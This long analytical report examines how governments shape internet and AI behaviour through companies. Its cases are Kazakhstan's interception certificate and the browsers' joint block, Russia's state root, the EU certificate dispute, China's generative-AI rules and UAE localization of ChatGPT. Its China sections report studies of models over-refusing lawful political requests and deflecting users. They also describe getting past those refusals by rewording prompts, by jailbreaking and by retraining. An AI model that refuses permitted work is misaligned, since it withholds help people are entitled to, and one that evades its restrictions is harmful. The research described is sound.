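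According to Kazpravda.kz's *Любые правонарушения будут пресекаться*, the prosecutor general's office said that the certificate protected people from hacking, pornography and calls to terrorism or suicide, and that anyone who intercepted data illegally faced up to five years in prison. Officials did have a practical problem, because encryption hides which page of a site a person is reading. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, a study by a project that collects censorship measurements from volunteers, gives the example of Vice News. In 2015 a Kazakh court ruled against certain Vice pages about the Islamic State, and because providers could not block single pages, they blocked the whole site. Interception would have allowed narrower blocking, but only by letting the state read all other traffic to the sites it intercepted.

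### What independent measurement found

The plan dated from November 2015, when Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require such a certificate for foreign traffic. It dropped the idea after several organisations sued. Around the same time, it asked Mozilla to add a Kazakh government root certificate to Firefox's trusted list. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared the state would use the certificate for interception.

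When interception began on 17 July 2019, Sundara Raman and colleagues found a way to study it from abroad. A browser's opening message names the site it wants in unencrypted text, and the Kazakh equipment reacted to that name whether the message was entering or leaving the country. The researchers could therefore connect from North America to a server in Kazakhstan, request google.com and see whether a false certificate came back. They tested 6,736 servers this way and received a false certificate from 459 of them, or 7 percent. From a computer inside Kazakhstan, they received one from 1,598, or 24 percent. These percentages count servers, so they don't measure the share of people affected. Every affected connection passed through Kazakhtelecom.

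The researchers also tested the 10,000 most popular websites and found that 37 domain names triggered interception. Twenty belonged to Google, seven to Facebook and its services, and seven to the Russian company Mail.Ru. Twitter was among the other three. The researchers suspected surveillance because a system built to stop hackers would be unlikely to concentrate on social networks and email. They saw no sign that the equipment altered any pages, though they could not rule it out.

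Most of the targeted sites instruct browsers to refuse any connection with a doubtful certificate, so anyone who had not installed the state's root certificate, as the text message asked, could not click past the warning. Nobody outside the government knows how many people installed it. The researchers asked some of the targeted companies, and none could share figures.

The system ran on and off for three weeks and stopped on 7 August. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020) attributes the president's decision to halt it to public outcry, but adds that he left its legal basis in place. According to the American digital rights group EFF, the National Security Committee called the programme a successful pilot that might return.

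### The browsers' refusal

On 21 August Mozilla (2019) announced that it and Google had jointly blocked the certificate. The Next Web's *Google, Apple, and Mozilla won't budge on Kazakhstan's sneaky plot* (2019) cited a Reuters report that Apple was doing the same for Safari. Chrome normally accepts certificates that users add by hand, because web developers need them for testing and companies use them to monitor their own networks. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) argued that nobody should use this feature to intercept traffic on the public internet. Google also added the block to Chromium, the code on which many other browsers are built, so that those browsers would block the certificate too.

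The companies were overriding a change their users had made to their own devices. Mozilla defended this by arguing that people in Kazakhstan had no meaningful choice about installing the certificate. That defence is reasonable but incomplete, because a person who needed Gmail for work might have preferred a monitored account to none. Mozilla could only advise that person to try a virtual private network or Tor, a browser that hides where its traffic goes.

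Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020. During a cybersecurity exercise in the capital, users received messages telling them to install a new certificate to keep reaching foreign sites. An official from the State Technical Service told a briefing that about 70 percent of traffic was now encrypted and that the state had no other way to find prohibited content in it. On 18 December, Mozilla announced in *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (Erwin and Wilson, 2020) that it would block this certificate as well, along with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The new root certificate was valid from February 2020, so Kazakhstan seems to have prepared it within months of browsers blocking the old one.

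Between 2021 and 2024, OONI's volunteers still found certificates of this kind on 19 networks and for 14 sites. The sites included Pinterest and several Russian and Kyrgyz news sites, but not Google or Facebook. Firefox rejected the roots behind the certificates. The operators also let the certificates expire, once for almost two years, so even people who had installed the roots as the government instructed would have seen an error. By then the system was mostly a clumsy way to block websites.

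### Why no browser broke ranks

The 2019 refusal came two weeks after the interception had stopped, so it cannot have caused the government's retreat. But it changed what would happen if the government tried again. If only Firefox had refused, Kazakh users would have seen errors in Firefox but not in Chrome, and many would have switched. Browser makers could then have gained users by accepting the certificate, which could have started a race to the bottom. Because all the main browsers refused, the government could resume interception only by cutting most of its citizens off from Google and Facebook.

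The refusal needed agreement from very few companies, because Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft make most of the browsers people use, and makers of smaller ones often build on Google's code. The companies also already had a rule to apply. They only had to decide whether an authority was signing for websites whose owners had not asked it to, and did not have to judge whether Kazakhstan's list of forbidden content was reasonable. The Global Network Initiative's code, by contrast, asks companies to weigh each government demand, which leaves much more room for two members to reach different answers.

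Money probably mattered as well. Browsers are free, and Kazakhstan has only about 20 million people. None of the four companies needed a licence to offer a browser there, whereas Google had needed one to run a search engine in China. A company that gave in would also have damaged trust in its browser elsewhere. The Kazakh government still wanted the browsers, which its banks, businesses and officials used, and it had no popular national browser to replace them.

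The companies blocked particular certificates, and Kazakhstan can make another. It can also intercept traffic where browser makers accept the practice. Profit.kz's *Работа единого интернет-шлюза и электронной почты* (2026) reports that, under rules in force since 12 July 2026, the State Technical Service inspects encrypted traffic from public bodies and now from the owners of critical digital facilities. The rules exempt ten categories, including banking, medicine and video calls. This inspection resembles a company monitoring its own staff, which Google had said was a proper use of the feature.

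### Russia's authority and the browser that accepts it

In Russia, the pressure came from foreign certificate authorities. When some of them withdrew in 2022, the state set up its own. The tax service, the state services portal, banks and some large online shops use the state's free certificates, while many other sites have kept foreign ones, according to Klerk.ru's *Сертификат НУЦ Минцифры*.

In June 2026 a large foreign certificate authority began cancelling the certificates of Russian companies. CNews' *Рунету объявили войну. Начались массовые отзывы цифровых сертификатов у российских сайтов* (2026) attributes this to new sanctions requirements from the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, and puts the number of domains affected at 15,000 to 20,000. CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026), using figures from Russian internet companies, reports that foreign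 authorities cancelled another 10,974 certificates at about 1,300 organisations from July to early November. The Japanese authority GlobalSign cancelled 4,830 of them and the Greek authority HARICA 3,456. The domain registrar Руцентр warned that companies not on any sanctions list could also lose their certificates, because anyone can file a complaint and the checks sometimes go wrong.

Each cancellation gives Russians a reason to trust the state's root certificate, which Yandex Browser already accepts. In July the digital ministry advised people to install it in Chrome, Safari and Edge so that banks and shops would keep opening properly, according to Интерфакс's *Минцифры призвало переходить на его сертификаты безопасности для доступа к российским сервисам*. Those browsers still let users add the Russian root by hand, but no longer the Kazakh one. Blocking the Russian root would cut people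 off from real Russian websites that have no other certificate.

The technical danger is the same as in Kazakhstan. A writer on a Russian Linux forum explains in *Ограничиваем сертификат Минцифры* (2026) that the government could in theory redirect users to a fake copy of a foreign site and sign it with its own certificate. The writer doubts it would do so except against a particular target, and suggests that users create a personal root certificate that accepts the ministry's signature only for sites they name. If browsers built in a similar limit, Russians could reach their banks without trusting the state to certify Google's site. So far, the sources on Russia describe the capability but document no case of mass interception with the ministry's root.

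Two conditions that held in Kazakhstan do not hold in Russia. Russia has a popular browser of its own, and the companies that issue website certificates have stopped serving many Russian customers.

### The European dispute over who may vouch for a website

Unlike Kazakhstan, the European Union had the power to tell browser makers whom to trust. Since 2014, EU law has provided for website certificates that show who legally owns a site. Companies supervised by national authorities issue them. Browser makers largely ignored these certificates, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise them.

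The Commission wanted people to know whom they were dealing with online. Supporters also disliked that a few mostly American companies could decide which European authorities browsers trusted. Their complaint has some force, because *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) found that browser makers' lists of trusted authorities still differed, including on government bodies. But the paper calls government roots dangerous and hardly justifiable, and recommends that governments get certificates from ordinary authorities, as companies do.

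Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the proposal in November 2023. They feared that browsers would have to keep trusting an authority approved by a member state even if it signed false certificates, which would let one government intercept traffic across the Union. The EU adopted the law in 2024 with concessions. Browsers must recognise certificates from approved authorities and display the owner's identity, but they can choose how to secure the encryption and can act against a particular certificate if they have well-founded concerns about a security breach.

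No evidence suggests that the Commission wanted to read anyone's messages. Still, the browser makers could not treat the EU as they had treated Kazakhstan, because the EU is one of their largest markets and can fine them. They had to argue for their rule while legislators were writing the law.

### Matching lists for images of child sexual abuse

Even states that disagree about nearly everything else online forbid images of child sexual abuse. More than 170 have joined a United Nations protocol that requires them to outlaw such images. Companies enforce the ban partly through shared lists that let a service recognise a known image without keeping a copy.

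The best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. It shrinks a picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting numbers, called a hash, serve as a fingerprint. Analysts at bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain examine reported images and add the fingerprints of illegal ones to a list. When someone uploads a picture, the service compares its fingerprint with each one on the list and treats the picture as a copy if the distance between any two falls below a set threshold. This catches resized or compressed copies. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

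American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but not to look for it, so much of the matching there is voluntary. A company loses almost nothing by taking part, since no legitimate customer wants the material and no government will punish a company for removing it.

Cooperation weakens when the task goes beyond known photographs. A list of known images cannot be used to identify new ones, so companies use software that estimates whether an image shows abuse, and it makes more mistakes. Countries also define the offence differently. Britain bans possession of some drawn images of child abuse, while Japan's possession law excludes drawings. Realistic AI-generated pictures have made this difference more important.

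The sharpest dispute was over private storage and messages. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with such a list before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add other pictures, such as a protest poster, and that users, and perhaps Apple, could not tell which picture a fingerprint represented. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. The researchers did not object to the norm, but they did not trust states to use the list only for its intended purpose.

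### What keeps a norm narrow

Their worry was reasonable. Kazakh law lets prosecutors ask for material to be blocked without a court order, and according to OONI the grounds include the sexual exploitation of minors, extremism, unlicensed gambling and calls to join unauthorised public gatherings. A provider that agreed to enforce the whole list in order to protect children would also be helping to stop protests.

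The same technology can also be used to enforce broader norms. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of fingerprints for terrorist images and videos, which works in much the same way as the lists for child abuse. But governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and the same video can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a war crime on another, so each company decides for itself whether to remove a match. Context rarely changes whether a photograph of child abuse should be removed, and browser makers can check who controls a website's name without considering what the site publishes.

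Even on a clear question, a shared rule can fail if a powerful government opposes it. The ban on child abuse images holds largely because governments want it too, so it has seldom been tested by a state's opposition. The browser rule was tested in Kazakhstan, and it survived because four companies could refuse without losing much. Even there, it protected only the encryption. OONI found at least 17 news sites and the websites of 73 tools for evading censorship blocked in the country, and no browser maker had promised to do anything about those. Most governments would support an AI developer's refusal to help make nerve gas, but not a promise to describe the Tiananmen killings accurately in every country.

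## China's rules for generative AI and the models made under them

Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to keep a long list of political content out of its answers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued these rules with six other government bodies as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They are probably the clearest example of an AI value regime, so China is a good place to check whether a government's demands show up in models' answers.

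### What the 2023 measures require

Article 4 requires providers to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party adopted these twelve values in 2012, and they include prosperity, democracy, equality, patriotism and the rule of law. They are too general to grade a chatbot's answers against, but the same article also bans specific content. Providers may not offer content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, undermines social stability, or spreads ethnic hatred, obscenity or false information. China's 2010 white paper had already banned much of this from websites.

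The CAC's April 2023 draft, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, was stricter than the final version. It required everything a system generated to reflect the core values, and its ban extended to content that might upset the economic or social order. The Decoder reported that the final version drops a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan and asks companies to take effective measures toward these goals, whereas the draft expected them to succeed every time. The looser requirement was realistic, since no developer can check every sentence a model might produce. Companies still face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws, and regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct it.

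The measures cover services offered to the mainland public, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. So a Chinese developer could, in principle, build a model only for foreigners without meeting Article 4. Foreign services that reach people in China have to comply. Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against those that don't, which in practice means blocking them.

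Google's censored search engine only had to leave out other people's pages, but a chatbot's provider is responsible for the text the chatbot generates, because Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of that content. When a provider finds illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

### From security assessment to registration

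Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators had already applied this test to recommendation algorithms under rules from March 2022, according to an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. The test is broad enough to include almost any chatbot open to the public.

A technical committee called TC260 sets out the details of the assessment. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* appeared as guidance in February 2024. The national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes compliance guides, counts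 31 categories of risk in the standard. They fall into five groups: breaches of the core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine.

A developer first samples each source of training text and rejects any source whose sample is more than 5 percent illegal or harmful. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover the 31 risks.

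TC260's 2024 document sets the pass marks. The developer tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from its question bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. In samples of 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 5 percent of those it should answer.

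A model therefore can't pass by refusing every political question. CSET notes that the document includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. Developers have a reason to train a model to give acceptable answers as well as to refuse, and a test that counts only refusals will miss those answers.

The national standard is formally a recommendation, but a company must pass the assessment before launching a public chatbot, so it has little reason to invent a different method. The company then files through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC publishes the names of the services that complete the process. A company that builds an app on a listed model needs only a simpler local registration.

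By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the CAC added 48 services and 46 apps in January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026), and 72 services and 49 apps in March and April. If none has closed, the totals at the end of April were 868 services and 530 apps. Cao (2026), writing for the state newspaper China Daily, put the number of generative AI users in China at 602 million in December 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier.

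After a model launches, inspectors can still ask its provider to explain its training data, the rules its staff use to label that data, and its algorithms. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the CAC's account of a campaign from April to July 2025, during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content.

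Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has required labels on AI-generated content, and in 2026 the government issued measures for chatbots that imitate human companions. Neither replaced the 2023 measures, and services were still filing under them in 2026.

### Refusals and false answers in models up to 2025

To test whether models made in China censor more than others, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, some in 2023 and the rest in 2025. They took the topics from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

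When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models, from OpenAI and Meta, refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Refusal rates were lower in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology or a generally cautious design can't fully explain it.

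Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out essential facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models they scored. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8 percent of the time, within the range of the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. This may have been an ordinary mistake by a model trained on little text about him, but censorship could also have caused it by removing him from the Chinese training text.

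The study can't prove that the law caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect, which is consistent with the law causing refusals. But Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its low refusal rate equally well.

Refusals also affect only a small share of subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used prompts built from Wikipedia articles on a wide range of topics, reports that DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese between July and September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused more often, at 3.9 percent, and GPT-5 less often, at 1.2 percent. GPT-5's refusals included political animosity and political discourse. DeepSeek's concentrated on subjects such as the persecution of intellectuals in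 China, so someone who never asks about Chinese politics would hardly notice the difference.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI asked 190 questions on Chinese history and politics in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek V3.1, one of the three, repeated such narratives at a rate of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models (Ticong 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

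Even at the higher of those rates, most answers contained none of the narratives. CAISI also had a political reason to publish the result, which it released with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that American AI "dominates". It looked only for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Its findings still agree with those of Pan and Xu, who had no such task.

The language of the question made more difference in CAISI's next test. In November 2025 it examined Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set since testing DeepSeek, so the two models' figures can't be compared. The results suggest that the model's slant mainly affects people who write in Chinese, including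 those outside China.

### Tests of 2026 models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered capability and cost and reported no censorship test. Independent researchers have tested that model and its contemporaries. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts supporting given claims. The claims included 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented statements critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The researchers asked for each post in four ways, from a plain request to one in which the user poses as a campaigner. The table gives the percentage of responses that stated the claim without weakening it.

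| Model | Developer | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 96 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 88 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 96 | 41 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google (US) | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 70 | 83 |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral (France) | 96 | 98 |

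Three of the four Chinese models fell by 55 to 78 points. GLM 5.2 fell by only 7, less than OpenAI's model, so nationality alone doesn't predict how a model will respond. Its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), also made ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's study. GLM 5.2's small drop may therefore reflect one developer's choices under the same law. It may also reflect the language of the test, because all the prompts were in English and the Chinese rules matter most for Chinese users.

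*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had versions set in China, the United States and invented towns, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance, refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in the United States and 28.5 percent of those set in invented towns. Since the requests were otherwise the same, general caution can't explain the gap.

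They also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or to organise other people, and whether the cause supported or opposed the government. The models partly followed the pattern of China's microblog censors, who were strictest about organising. Refusals rose from 24 percent for opinions to 54 percent for organising when the cause supported the government, and from 42 to 66 percent when it opposed the government.

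The 42 percent figure is surprising because human censors often let such criticism stand. The models could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that always cooperated correctly classified 95 percent of the critical opinions as involving no organising. Developers may make their models refuse too much because a regulator is more likely to punish a dangerous answer than a needless refusal. The official limit on refusals does little to prevent this, because it applies to a set of questions that the developer writes.

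Counting only outright refusals also understates the problem in Chinese, because the models often deflected, for example by sending the user to official channels without helping. Deflections made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Pan and Xu's method, which looked for short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", would probably have missed many of them.

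Some findings weaken a purely national explanation. The American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. They may have been protecting users, because organising a petition can be dangerous in China, or they may have learned to associate China with danger from their training text. When Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, the Chinese models seemed stricter specifically about politics, but the difference was not statistically reliable and disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded.

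### What the developer trains in and what the service filters

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. Quelle and colleagues sent Kimi K3 200 China-critical prompts, and Moonshot's API returned an error instead of an answer to 55 of them. The model complied with about 48 (24 percent), and the remaining 97 or so got past the API's filter but produced a refusal or a weakened post. The filter therefore accounts for a little over a third of the failures and the model for the rest. Pan and Xu found that some prompts made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject and then erase the conversation from the user's history.

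Users who run a downloaded copy avoid such a filter, but Ticong reports that CAISI still found the party's narratives in DeepSeek's models when it ran them that way. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's status, cites research finding that DeepSeek R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it, which a filter on DeepSeek's own website could not cause.

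Other researchers have looked for the slant inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal activity of two models and finds patterns, called features, that only one has. It identified a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Because the feature is part of the model, the researchers could strengthen and weaken it in steps to test its effect. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, grade the answers to 30 neutral questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang.

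Training text can also carry Chinese censorship into models made elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summarises a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents from state-directed media in CulturaX, a public training dataset. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) used a program that tells censored Chinese text from uncensored text with 91 percent accuracy, and found signs of censorship in the output of every model it tested. Fortune adds that there is no proof that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models. Their developers collected Chinese writing from the web that decades of censorship had already shaped.

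### How a model's training crosses borders

The Great Firewall keeps foreign content out of China but has little effect on what people elsewhere can find. A refusal trained into an open-weight model, by contrast, goes wherever people copy the file, including to countries whose governments have never asked for it. Liu and colleagues, who make this comparison, say it holds only for restrictions in the model's parameters, which their experiments couldn't separate from restrictions in the online service. The tests on downloaded copies suggest that at least some restrictions are in the parameters.

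Chinese law doesn't require developers to apply these limits abroad. But a company that has already trained one model to pass the assessment has little reason to train another for foreign users. Yahoo made a similar choice on a smaller scale when it banned Nazi items for everybody because that was simpler than keeping separate rules for France.

The top American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). At one conference, President Xi Jinping promised to provide AI as an "international public good" and launched a China-led AI organisation.

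Low prices also attract users. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that leading models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba cost roughly 60 to 90 percent less to use than their top American equivalents. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models handled about 11 percent of the text that American firms processed before February 2026. Their weekly share then rose above 30 percent and peaked at 46 percent. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models sped up the change. During the roughly eighteen days it lasted, Lindy, an American startup, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek.

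These figures exaggerate how many people are affected. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models easily and care about price. Its figures also leave out ChatGPT and large companies' direct contracts with American suppliers. Downloads vary greatly between models. DeepSeek's rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, but Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 in their first months, according to CAISI.

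Much of this use, such as sorting invoices, probably has nothing to do with politics and wouldn't be affected by a slant on Xinjiang. But it can be hard to predict where a restriction will appear. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. They also mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen, which raised concerns that it had inherited censorship from the underlying model. Geologists who use such a tool may not know that it is built on a Chinese model.

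### What retraining has and has not changed

Anyone with the skill and some computing power can retrain an open-weight model, whereas nobody outside China can alter the Great Firewall. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further on questions about subjects censored in China. It reported that the new model answered these questions with almost no loss of reasoning ability. Retraining had removed much of the censorship in English, but testers soon found that the model still refused many requests written in Chinese, the language in which China's rules matter most.

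Further training works best for removing refusals and stock phrases, because post-training put them there. Restoring facts is harder. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left events such as protests largely absent from Chinese text, and a model that never read about an event can't describe it even without the refusal. The developer would have to supply the missing history. Models trained on large amounts of foreign text have less of this problem, which may be why changing the prompt can be enough to get an answer. When Liu and colleagues used a program to reword requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, the models gave the requested help in 74.5 percent of cases.

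A determined user can therefore get around most of the restrictions, as one in China can get around the firewall, but few people will try if they don't know an answer is incomplete. A company that picks a model on price has little reason to retrain it, since retraining adds cost and has no obvious customer. Distillation can also pass the restrictions on to new models whose makers never chose them.

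Retraining also doesn't give most people in China an uncensored model. A company there may privately run a version with the censorship removed, but before offering it to the public, it would have to put the model through the same security assessment, which requires the model to refuse the same questions.

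## ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates: regional versions and the race to the bottom

China's restrictions affect foreigners because people abroad use Chinese models. The government of the United Arab Emirates, which cannot build a leading model, has asked a foreign company to adapt one. If developers agree to requests like this, AI systems' values could differ by country even though companies in only two countries make the most capable models.

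### What Semafor reported in February 2026

Semafor's 6 February news report, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), describes a ChatGPT that OpenAI was building with G42, tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials said the version was for the Emirati government's use. Albergotti expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and perhaps to restrict some content, though the parties were still working out the details.

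A single unnamed source who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's. The source did not say that OpenAI had agreed to this. The claim is plausible because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

OpenAI planned to adapt an existing model through post-training because training a new one would cost too much. A person familiar with the technique told Albergotti that small adjustments can bring out a dialect already present in the model's original training text. Post-training could probably add a political line too, since fine-tuning on ordinary conversations shifted a small Llama model's stance on immigration in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment. But the model wouldn't follow that line every time, and users can sometimes get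 around a model's restrictions through prompting, which is known as jailbreaking.

Everyone else in the Emirates would keep the global ChatGPT, altered only where Emirati law bans certain content. OpenAI planned to tell users when a restriction applied. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights is told that the request breaks local law. A ban on promotion could thus be applied to people who are only asking about rights.

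### What has happened since

Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced a release of the version that Semafor described, though they have signed several other deals.

Four days after the report, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 company, to put AI into the emirate's core operations, beginning with procurement and staff management. By August, OpenAI had begun processing some customers' requests in the UAE. On 2 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements.

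The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes a project that translates government rules into a form software can apply, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check permit and certificate applications. Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) reports that the system is already in use for food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Another agreement covers investment analysis at Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring Frontier, OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents across an organisation, to government, companies and education. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that the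 state oil company ADNOC will also use Frontier.

A model that checks a shipment of cheese against Emirati import rules will give different answers from one that checks it against French rules, without any difference in values. So far, the Emirates has visibly bought AI that can apply its own laws. The education part of the five-year agreement deserves more attention, because a political line would matter more in a classroom than in a ministry, where officials already write what the government wants. There is no public evidence that the school products will promote a political line.

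### Which of OpenAI's rules bind which version

OpenAI published its localization rules in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) on the day of Semafor's report. The company argues that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models, and that the others want more than a translated product. Its only named example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which follows the local curriculum and teaching methods.

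The Estonian case is mostly harmless. A pupil learning mathematics benefits from a tutor that knows the order in which the school teaches it. But the curriculum also includes history, and Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government denies. An assistant that follows the Estonian curriculum will take Estonia's side. Most historians would agree with it, so the model would probably need no retraining to give that answer. The word "localization" covers both this and following an Emirati political line, but the two differ in whether the local version agrees with what a careful answer would have said anyway.

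The February post refers to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave. Some of the rules, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every deployment. Others are promises about products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The October 2025 text encourages, but does not require, organisations that buy ChatGPT and developers who use the API to follow the consumer principles.

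| Rule | Consumer ChatGPT | Versions for governments, companies and schools |
|---|---|---|
| No help with violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No targeted or scaled manipulation, and no eroding of participation in civic processes | Binding | Binding |
| Protection of individuals' privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Promised | Encouraged |
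| Local adaptation may not change the substance or balance of facts | Promised | Encouraged |
| A notice in each response when the law has removed or added content | Promised | Required by the section on local law, which names no type of product |

Estonia's pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to institutions. On a plain reading, the promise about the balance of facts covers neither Estonian pupils nor Emirati officials. The Model Spec's reason for the difference is that anyone can still use the consumer product. That helps only where the consumer product stays available and people think to check it.

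OpenAI's wording on local law has also changed. The October text says that localization should never override any principle above the lowest level of authority, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's February post makes a similar promise without the exception, and adds that localization may affect language or tone but not the facts presented. The February wording looks stricter, but the exception seems to still apply in practice. The same post explains how ChatGPT will mark content omitted because of legal requirements, and omitting a fact changes the balance of facts in an answer.

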